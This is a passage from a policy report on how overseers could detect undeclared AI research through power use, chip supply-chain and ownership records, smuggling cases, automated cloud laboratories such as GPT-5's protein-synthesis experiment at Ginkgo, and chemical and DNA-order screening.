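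Overseers can also use power measurements to check a site's accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an operator declare all its computing, that overseers rerun samples on chips they trust, and that sensors measure whether the declared work accounts for the site's total power use. A gap would indicate undeclared work. This method applies material accounting to computing, and it doesn't require a sensor to recognise each task. It does require secure sensors, trusted computers for the reruns, and a good estimate of how much power each task should take. The paper lists all three as unfinished research or infrastructure.

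### Why research is harder to recognise than training

All of these tests were designed to detect training, not research, and AI-driven research includes both training and inference. When an AI agent reads results, plans an experiment or writes code, the chips run inference, as they do when a customer uses the same model. The agent's experiments may then train hundreds of small models. Someone who could perfectly separate training from inference would still not know how much of the inference was research, or whether a training run was an experiment or an update to a commercial product.

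The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues shows how easily small experiments could go unnoticed. One large job makes up 90% of the AI load, and the method tests whether that job is training or inference. Several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background in both cases, so the method treats them as noise, which is sensible for enforcing a limit on large training runs. But a data centre full of AI agents running small experiments could look more like the case with no large training run.

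Checking work against a declaration would suit a site that does the same few things every day, but research keeps producing new kinds of work. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed a version of this check in 2024, noted that inspectors would need access to the code whenever a new type of work with its own power signature appeared. A fast-moving laboratory could therefore either need constant inspection or keep setting off alarms.

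*AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* notes that companies commonly build AI data centres for either training or inference, so a building's design sometimes offers a clue to its use. But an inference site is just as suitable for running research agents.

### Data centres that make their own power

Many developers now build gas power plants beside their data centres because a grid connection can take years. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the total announced capacity of these plants rose from about 90 gigawatts in June to over 100 in October. Over the same period, the capacity in operation nearly doubled and the capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. The announced total is about five times the capacity of all the sites on Epoch AI's list. Most of the announced capacity is still only planned, and developers may never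 build some of it.

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because a dedicated plant need not be on the data centre's site. The project also estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 gigawatts to data centres that Anthropic has contracted to use, about a quarter of the power at the sites the project could identify.

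A data centre that never connects to the grid has no electricity meter for a utility to read, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a straightforward way to defeat power monitoring. But on-site generation leaves other traces. In the United States, large gas plants and backup generators normally need air permits. Thomas's tracker at Cleanview combines these permits with company filings, county site plans and satellite images, and covers more than 100 plants. One of them, at Novva's data centre in West Jordan, Utah, is among the largest on-site plants operating in the country and started up with almost no media attention.

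The plant also gives off a lot of heat. Better Data Center Project finds that 80% of the on-site capacity serving Anthropic consists of simple turbines and engines, which waste more fuel than modern combined-cycle plants. A simple turbine typically turns 35–40% of its fuel's energy into electricity. To supply 100 megawatts, it would therefore release 150 to 185 megawatts as heat, on top of the 100 megawatts of heat that the data centre gives off from using the electricity.

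On-site generation can make a site easier to find but its activity harder to follow. A utility's records show how much power a customer used each hour, while a permit for an on-site plant mainly shows what the plant is and how much it may run. The gas supplier's meter readings could fill some of that gap, but they are normally as private as the utility's records.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

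China's campaign against bitcoin mining is a rare test of how well a determined state can find hidden computing. In May and June 2021, the authorities began closing mines across the country. Because the state owns the main grid companies, they could get access to grid records that most overseers would lack.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre that tracks bitcoin mining, estimated that China had 46% of the world's mining power in April 2021. Its estimate fell to zero for July and August, returned to about 22% in September, and was still 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, and it thought many in China had probably kept working in secret and made their connections appear to come from abroad. The apparent halt in mining was therefore probably in large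 part a failure of measurement. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was still about 14%.

Some local officials may have known about the mines and left them alone, since mines brought in money and used surplus electricity. The figures don't distinguish mines that officials tolerated from those the state failed to find.

Mining is also easier to spread across many sites than AI training. Mining machines barely need to communicate with each other, so an owner can put a few wherever power is cheap, while the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly. Inference falls somewhere in between, because separate copies of a model can run in separate places. Hidden AI work would be harder to discover in another respect, because AI research inside a company produces no public record comparable to Bitcoin's. Bitcoin miners have to connect to a public network to earn anything,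 and outsiders can estimate the total computing power used for mining from that network's records. They can also use the miners' internet addresses to estimate, much less reliably, how much of it is in each country.

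## What can purchases of chips and computing equipment reveal?

An overseer who can't find a data centre may still find records of the chips inside it. An AI chip passes through several companies, usually in several countries, before anyone uses it. Most of those companies keep count, because they charge for the chip, pay tax on it or need permission to ship it.

### From factory to data centre

A chip starts as a pattern of circuits on a silicon wafer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using a type of lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML builds. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast, stacked type that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. Chip designers such as Nvidia often sell the finished chips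 to companies that build them into servers, which then go to data centres.

| Step | Typical record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers ordered and finished | TSMC and the chip designer |
| Packaging | Packaging capacity each designer has used | TSMC and the chip designer |
| Memory | Supply contracts and deliveries | The three memory makers and their customers |
| Sale | Invoices and quarterly revenue | The designer and the server maker; revenue totals are public |
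| Shipment | Customs declarations, export licences, freight documents | Customs agencies and shipping companies |
| Installation | Serial numbers and equipment inventories | The data centre's owner or operator |

The first three steps are the easiest to monitor because an inspector would have to visit only a handful of companies. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, and that this will probably stay true for some years.

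An overseer can also check the counts from these steps against each other. If TSMC finished enough wafers and packages for a million chips, and the memory makers delivered enough memory for them, but the designer sold only half a million, the overseer would want to know why. Defective chips and unsold stock would explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) makes a public version of this count possible by estimating how much of the three components the leading chip designers use, though only the companies have the exact figures.

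Use is much harder to count because, once sold, the chips are spread across five giant cloud and internet companies, at least dozens of smaller AI cloud providers, and many more customers who rent from them. A chip can pass from one renter to another without anyone moving it or filling in a customs form.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database launched in April 2026, estimates how the world's AI chips are divided among companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to an owner. (They call the units chips, but the total fits Epoch AI's other estimates only if it is in H100-equivalents, where one new chip can count as two or more.)

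Epoch AI uses financial data to estimate how much Nvidia hardware each major customer owns. It starts with Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia's statements that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data centre sales. It divides that half among the customers using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's total capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, the proportion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. This is a sensible way to estimate ownership, but it does not trace any chip to a location.

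Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to Chinese companies as a group, mostly on the basis of Huawei's sales and Nvidia's sales of chips designed to comply with American export rules. It leaves about 3.36 million under "Other", a category that it says includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. CoreWeave, a well-known cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity, is in "Other" because Epoch hasn't estimated its share separately.

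Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. They use that number, which is a judgement, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound could be too high, because the untraced chips might belong to thousands of unrelated small buyers, or too low, because known buyers might secretly pass their chips on.

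The ownership count is also getting old. It seems to describe the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone equaled 2 million H100s, about a tenth of the 20.2 million in the ownership count. Epoch updated its sales data in November 2026, so the world total is easier to keep current than the list of owners.

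### Customs records and payments

Customs records can show where chips go after the sale, and payment records can show who really paid for them. Few plans for verifying an AI agreement use either. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include tracking chip production and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two include detecting illegal chip trade, and two include financial intelligence, which means examining payments for signs of hidden buyers.

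*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining supply-chain tracking with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. The agreement would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so an overseer relying on payments alone would have to notice purchases as small as those ordinary companies routinely make.

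Customs data work better for large flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records and estimates of domestic production suggest that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* notes that the standard product codes can't separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. Import records also omit chips that a country makes for itself. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use trade data to track AI-related imports, treat their figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds.

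Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal more than either record alone. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as differences in how countries record goods in transit, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

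A sudden rise in imports is even harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported about $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Malaysia could have been filling new data centres, passing the equipment on to China, or both, while buyers were also hurrying to beat a planned American export rule.

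Records of individual shipments are more specific but capture much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian discrepancy. C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These purchase records can identify the final user, which customs data rarely do, but private companies don't have to publish their purchases this way.

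Payment records can reveal a buyer whom shipping records conceal. In August 2025 the Department of Justice announced charges against two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company that had allegedly exported chips to China without a licence since October 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports that investigators found at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies had never paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million in January 2024. An overseer would need both sets of records to see the mismatch, and bank records are normally private.

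### The Supermicro case

ALX involved about 1,600 chips. A much larger case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use, then sent them on to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

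Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which is more computing power than the first building at Abilene holds. Some of the servers may not have reached China. The indictment specifically describes $510 million of servers as diverted there over a few weeks in April and May 2025, and Epoch's model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth ended up there.

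In their announcement, prosecutors don't explain what first alerted investigators, but the purchases raised suspicion inside Supermicro. As *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts from the indictment, the company's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits as the customer's orders grew, partly because the customer didn't have enough data centre space for everything it was buying. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted, supplied false leases and showed auditors non-working replicas of the servers. Supermicro audited a warehouse in August 2025 and the Commerce Department inspected in December, by which time the real servers had allegedly gone.

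The scheme to divert Supermicro's AI servers began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), so it ran for about 26 months before the government inspection and 29 months before the charges, though Supermicro's own staff had doubts earlier. The first building at the Abilene data centre took less than 16 months from land clearing to operation, so someone receiving diverted chips could have built a data centre and begun using it well before the case came to light.

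The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026. The charges against the other two remain allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which says the defendants deceived it. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced another smuggling case in October, involving more than $300 million of servers.

Comparing purchases with installed equipment, a form of material accounting, can reveal gaps that no one has admitted. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the unexplained chips went to China.

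Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that 660,000 were smuggled into China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that journalists and authorities have found about a quarter of it, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, Epoch estimated the total from the number of Chinese dealers and their typical sales. That method gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

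### The memory shortage of 2026

AI's demand for components is straining the companies that make them. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the strain on the chip supply chain was increasing, with spending on AI chips climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Memory is in especially short supply. AI orders and supply agreements take about half of available capacity, according to the market research firm IDC.

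This is strong early evidence that the AI industry as a whole is expanding, because memory makers have to supply their part before anyone can finish an AI chip. But it reveals very little about any one developer, because the demand that reaches memory makers combines everyone's orders. Memory makers sell to chip designers, who sell to server makers and cloud companies, who rent computing to developers.

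A single developer's expansion is hard to detect in market data because the market is so large. An extra 200,000 H100-equivalents would be a major expansion for most AI companies, but only about 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Memory prices could move by more than 1% because of a factory problem, a new chip that needs more memory, or customers buying early because they expect prices to rise. A shortage can also hide growth in a developer's demand, since a developer that wants twice as many chips may be unable to get them.

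### From purchases to research

Chip purchases usually precede use by weeks or months. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The servers still have to be built, shipped and installed. An outsider relying on quarterly accounts loses much of that lead time, because a chip delivered at the start of a quarter may not show up in published results for about four months, and by then it could be running.

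Orders appear earlier but are less reliable. By August 2024, for example, Google had reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, worth about $15 billion. Large buyers later cancelled or delayed some of their orders for that generation because of overheating.

The company that buys chips is often not the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, although both owned very little of the hardware. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now rents some of its computing to Anthropic and Google, so a record of SpaceX buying chips doesn't establish whose models those chips will train.

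Even a perfect record of who uses each chip would not separate research from other work. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development, including training, and about half to serve users. If the same split held in December, moving a fifth of the chips that served users to research would have given its researchers another 174,000 H100-equivalents without any new purchases. That is more computing power than the whole Supermicro case involved.

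Counting in H100-equivalents can also understate how much AI-driven research a set of chips can support. The unit measures how many simple calculations a chip can do per second, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

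## What traces do automated laboratories leave?

An automated laboratory can do a lot of research in a space too small to notice from outside. The A-Lab, where robots and an AI agent make and test battery materials, is down a marble staircase in a mining building at the University of California, Berkeley (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Transcriptic, an early cloud laboratory, kept its robots in enclosures about the size of a parking space, each holding about 20 devices (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019, *Laboratories in the cloud*). Satellite images would not show either one. An overseer would have to rely on records, and the company that runs the robots holds the most detailed ones.

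### From software order to returned data

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a cloud laboratory works. A customer creates a profile with personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the operator's software, which turns the plan into instructions for the machines. The customer may send in samples, or the operator may use its own stock. Many laboratories let the customer see the data almost immediately and adjust the experiment while the robots work. The customer then downloads the results, and sometimes the operator ships back a physical product.

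| Step | Typical record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Name, affiliation, contract, payment | The operator; the bank sees the payment |
| Planning the experiment | Machine-readable instructions | The customer and the operator; also the AI developer, if its model wrote them |
| Supplying materials | Orders, deliveries, batch numbers | The operator and its suppliers |
| Running the experiment | Robot commands, errors, timings | The operator; an equipment maker may see faults when it services a machine |
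| Returning results | Data files, sometimes a parcel | The customer and the operator; customs, if a parcel crosses a border |

Suppliers and equipment makers each see only part of what an automated laboratory does. A chemical company knows that the operator bought a certain salt, but usually not which customer's experiment it was for. An equipment maker knows where it installed a machine, and sometimes announces it publicly. In October 2026, Araceli Biosciences (2026) announced that Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, was adding one of its cell-imaging instruments to an automated laboratory called Nebula. Anyone reading the press release could learn that Nebula would be able to image cells at scale, but not how often or for whom.

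Governments see little of what automated laboratories do unless they ask. Brockmann and colleagues explain that sending certain pathogens, toxins or chemical ingredients to a laboratory abroad may require an export licence, which would create an official record. But most of what crosses the border is data, and early-stage results may fall under an exemption for basic research. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, cites the example of an experiment that someone designs on a laptop in one jurisdiction and robots carry out in another. In such a case, an overseer in the customer's country might be able to get only the payment record.

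### How much the operator understands

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that cloud laboratories automatically link each result to the commands that produced it. An overseer with access to these records would know exactly what the robots did, which is more than many handwritten notebooks would show. The purpose of the work is harder to establish. The Bulletin article warned that a cloud laboratory does not necessarily know what experiments its customers are running, whereas customers of an older contract research company have to explain what they want done.

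More recent evidence suggests that operators know more than that. For *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people in late 2025, only five of whom ran or worked in automated laboratories. They heard that setting up a new procedure still takes a lot of work by people on site, and they conclude that staff would probably notice a new type of experiment. But they warn that this kind of oversight may not keep up as laboratories take on more work with fewer people.

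Staff are also more likely to notice an unfamiliar method than a familiar one with an unusual purpose. Experts told Smith, Hanke and colleagues that many of the steps in harmful biological work look like standard laboratory operations. Operators said they don't currently sequence the DNA in customers' samples, so their records of what a sample contains may depend on the customer's description.

### GPT-5's experiment at Ginkgo

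In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo published an experiment that shows how little material a large research campaign can use. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how the two companies connected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open cells, instead of inside living cells.

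GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts. Robots mixed them, kept them warm and measured how brightly the fluorescent test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. After six rounds in six months, its best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe.

The robots used plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. A standard plate tested 78 different mixtures four times each and used the remaining wells for controls and reference samples. The preprint, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives figures for every round:

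| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any experimental results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It could use the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff had begun buying extra ingredients that it suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It got internet access, a computer, more laboratory data and the paper with the best published recipe; staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract |
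| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little changed |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Designs were selected by scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

The two publications give different totals. The preprint reports that GPT-5 designed 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures over the six rounds, although the mixtures listed for those rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's page reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, and attributes all 580 plates to the AI-driven system. The preprint gives the same larger totals near its end, but there they cover everything the researchers ran. It doesn't explain what the other 100 or so plates were for. Some may have been follow-up tests, since the researchers retested promising mixtures in plates with larger wells.

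None of this affects the main result, but it shows that material accounting can raise false suspicions. If a laboratory declared 480 plates and an overseer found that it had used 580, the 21% gap would look suspicious. Here, the same gap appeared between two public descriptions of one harmless project.

Each well held 20 microlitres, so 480 full plates would contain at most 3.7 litres. All 580 plates would hold at most about 4.5 litres. Before measuring the protein, the robots added another 60 microlitres of salt solution to each well, or about 11 litres for the 480 plates. The ingredients were also fairly cheap. The best published recipe cost $1,676 a litre, so 3.7 litres would cost about $6,200, though GPT-5's early mixtures were probably more expensive. Small volumes are normal in this kind of work. Transcriptic's robots pipetted only 79 litres for all its customers in all of 2017.

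Plastic was a bulkier trace than liquid. Each reaction plate needed a second plate to hold its ingredients, so the 480 designs used at least 960 plates. Ginkgo made the cell extract itself, bought plates and chemicals from ordinary laboratory suppliers, and paid an outside company, Genewiz, to produce the DNA in bulk. Someone who saw all the orders might have guessed that Ginkgo was working on cell-free protein synthesis, but orders for plates or salts would not have shown that GPT-5 was choosing the recipes.

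The digital record was far more informative. It included almost 150,000 data points, the batch numbers of ingredients, liquid-handling errors, and how long each plate had actually incubated. GPT-5 also wrote notebook entries explaining its analysis and proposing what to try next. *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty, who called first seeing such an entry "the really wild moment". Some of the work existed only in digital form. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed for each round because some failed an automatic check, and the rejected designs used no materials.

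The amount of material used was also a poor indicator of progress. Round 1 used the most plates and produced the most expensive protein, while the biggest improvement came in round 4, which used only 48 plates. Even someone with the full records couldn't tell how much of that improvement was due to GPT-5, because it gained new tools and information at the same time as people improved the DNA and the cell extract.

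People were involved throughout. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the supplies, and adjusted ingredients that the machines were dispensing badly. This is typical of today's automated laboratories. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a scale of hardware automation on which people still handle restocking, resetting and maintenance even at the highest level. All of these people could in principle tell an overseer what they saw.

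They don't check everything, though. Two of GPT-5's 480 plate designs had serious flaws that the researchers discovered only after the robots had run them. In one, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. The researchers knew the project well and had set up the automatic checks themselves. If they could miss an error that large, an operator with hundreds of customers could easily miss something less obvious in a routine order.

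### How many laboratories there are

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, documented 15 cloud laboratory organisations in five countries. Smith, Hanke and colleagues call RAND's survey the most detailed public one. But most of the 15 appear to be internal platforms that outside scientists cannot hire. In early 2026 only a handful sold access to outside users, mainly Emerald Cloud Lab, Ginkgo and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic). Strateos was already shifting towards installing its software at clients' sites.

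Becoming a customer of a cloud laboratory is also slower than the name suggests. Emerald's contracts reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. A new customer has to discuss the work with the operator, check that the equipment can do it and adapt the procedure to the operator's software. Unusual work needs more discussion, because cloud laboratories suit experiments built from an established set of operations. After this process, the operator will usually know who the customer is and roughly what the customer wants.

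A small number of operators should make oversight easier. Smith, Hanke and colleagues argue that a few central, monitored facilities would be easier to oversee consistently than many small laboratories where people do the work by hand. Proposals to screen customers at cloud laboratories also depend on having an operator to do the screening.

However, some customers are buying the robots themselves. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the drug company Novo, which used to hire Ginkgo as an outside research partner, is buying an autonomous laboratory from it for a new site in Waltham, Massachusetts. When Ginkgo runs an experiment for a client, it has its own record of the work. Once a client owns the robots, the client holds the records of the experiments, and Ginkgo has a record of the sale and perhaps of software support and repairs.

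Organisations announced several other large projects in the second half of 2026:

- Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in September, as Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reported.
- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, broke ground on an automated facility for studying microbes. Researchers will be able to use it free of charge, according to Stiffler (2026), in *New facility at Washington national lab will give researchers free access*.
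- Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme called Discovery Labs, Newsroom America reported on 1 December. Amazon's researchers will use the AI and robotic laboratories of a company called Lila Sciences to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials.

These projects are easy to find because their owners want publicity. A new building also gives overseers some advance warning. But $100 million is small compared with spending on data centres. At 2025 prices it would buy about 3,200 H100s, which would draw only about 3 megawatts. An organisation could hide a laboratory of this size in an ordinary commercial building, and an overseer would have little chance of finding it from images or electricity use.

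Smaller set-ups are even harder to spot. A basic liquid-handling robot costs about $16,000, roughly half the 2025 price of an H100, and free software lets an AI coding tool control it. Universities, hospitals and companies buy these robots for routine work, so a purchase is little evidence of AI-driven research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if AI systems can send work to unregulated equipment elsewhere. People who use a robot in their own laboratory don't have to place an order with an operator. But such a robot can do much less than a cloud laboratory. Cheap liquid handlers work with a limited range of other instruments, and their owners still need to know enough biology to prepare the materials and work out why an experiment failed.

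Equipment purchases would become even less informative if AI could automate the machines a laboratory already has. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system that starts with anything from an empty room to a working automated laboratory and develops the layout, robot skills and procedures that a new experiment needs. In a demonstration on the project's website, Bai, Zhao and colleagues used it to make quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. Starting from an empty room would require many purchases, but a laboratory that already had robot arms and instruments might become much more autonomous without buying anything an overseer would notice.

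### Why experiments take time

Most of GPT-5's plates had to incubate for 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, though some went into a shaking incubator for six hours instead. The quantum dots needed eight hours at 60 °C. These experiments are quick compared with tests on living animals or ageing batteries, which can take months. Cell-free synthesis is popular partly because nothing has to grow.

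But incubation took up only a small part of the six months that GPT-5's experiment lasted, since six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days. The rest of the time went on other work, such as preparing and running hundreds of plates, finding new ingredients, correcting solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately and improving the cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, even though each plate needed less than a day and a half in the incubator.

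This affects how long overseers can count on laboratory research being slow. The chemistry sets the five-day minimum, at least for six consecutive rounds under those conditions. Much of the remaining time goes to logistics and engineering, and better robots and a well-stocked storeroom could shorten it. By 2020, one mobile robot that Tobias and Wahab describe had already done 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, or about one every 17 minutes.

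The A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Sisson, but it stops if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If the robots can't fix the problem, a graduate student gets a message, sometimes in the middle of the night. The student may be able to clear some faults remotely, but if an ingredient has run out, more has to be delivered.

Laboratories can save time by running more experiments at once, as GPT-5 did when it tested 7,502 mixtures in its first round. This works well for comparing many recipes, but less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last. It also leaves a larger material trace, because a laboratory that runs ten times as many plates to make up for slow chemistry will need about ten times as many deliveries.

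Computer research has fewer of these delays. A developer can move chips from serving customers to running experiments without waiting for a delivery, and can copy an AI agent as many times as its hardware allows, whereas copying a laboratory means buying, installing and calibrating more robots. Even a very capable AI system would therefore probably take longer to turn an idea into a tested material or medicine than into tested software. That gives overseers more time to notice a sudden change in laboratory research, although the AI system's own abilities could improve through work done entirely on computers.

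Checking the results takes time too. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later published a correction. An overseer counting experiments or claimed discoveries in 2023 would have seen a sharp acceleration, some of which outside experts showed to be doubtful.

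The extra time helps only if someone outside the laboratory can see the records while the work is going on. Ginkgo could follow GPT-5's experiment plate by plate for six months. OpenAI published its account after the final round, so an overseer who relied on publications would have had no warning from it.

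## What do purchases of chemicals and biological materials reveal?

A laboratory's suppliers know what it buys, and governments already expect some of them to check who is buying. These checks cover only a small share of laboratory supplies, mainly items that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The two main systems are export controls and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

### Export controls

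A company normally needs a licence from its own government to export a controlled chemical, microbe or piece of equipment, and the government considers the buyer and the intended use. Many countries control similar items because they belong to the Australia Group, an informal body with 43 participants, including the United States, Britain, every EU member state and the EU itself. Brockmann and colleagues explain that the participants agree on common lists of materials, equipment, technology and software. Each government then issues licences and enforces the rules under its own law.

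Chemicals are also subject to international inspection. Members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention declare certain chemicals and facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can visit the facilities. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no equivalent body.

An overseer would learn little about AI-driven research from export licences. A laboratory doesn't need a licence to buy from a supplier in its own country, and most of what it buys isn't on export control lists. The records also depend on exporters knowing the rules. Brockmann and colleagues find that large, established companies generally know them, and recommend that governments do more to reach newer companies, including the operators of cloud laboratories.

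### Synthetic DNA

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a supplier as a computer file and receive the DNA by post. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the sequence with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If there is a match, staff check whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason for the order. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a blog post about a study by Acelas and colleagues, lists what staff look at: the customer's institution, email address, publications and patents, and whether the customer is on a sanctions list.

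Customer screening costs roughly ten times as much per order as checking the sequence. Acelas and colleagues found that AI models could cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer by gathering the information for a human reviewer, who would still decide whether to ship the order.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists built a virus chemically, and to software that private groups developed for DNA companies a few years later. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three policy options: voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and public purchasing, and a law that applies to everyone. Britain currently relies on guidance, the United States is introducing funding conditions,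 and the European Commission has proposed a law.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A November policy will make federally funded researchers buy from certified suppliers; it takes full effect in October 2027 | Screening orders from privately funded buyers |
| European Union | The Commission has proposed EU-wide duties | Screening, unless national law requires it |
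| Britain | The government has issued guidance, and ministers are considering legislation | Following the guidance |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that certified suppliers must use screening software that NIST, the US standards agency, has verified. They must also verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

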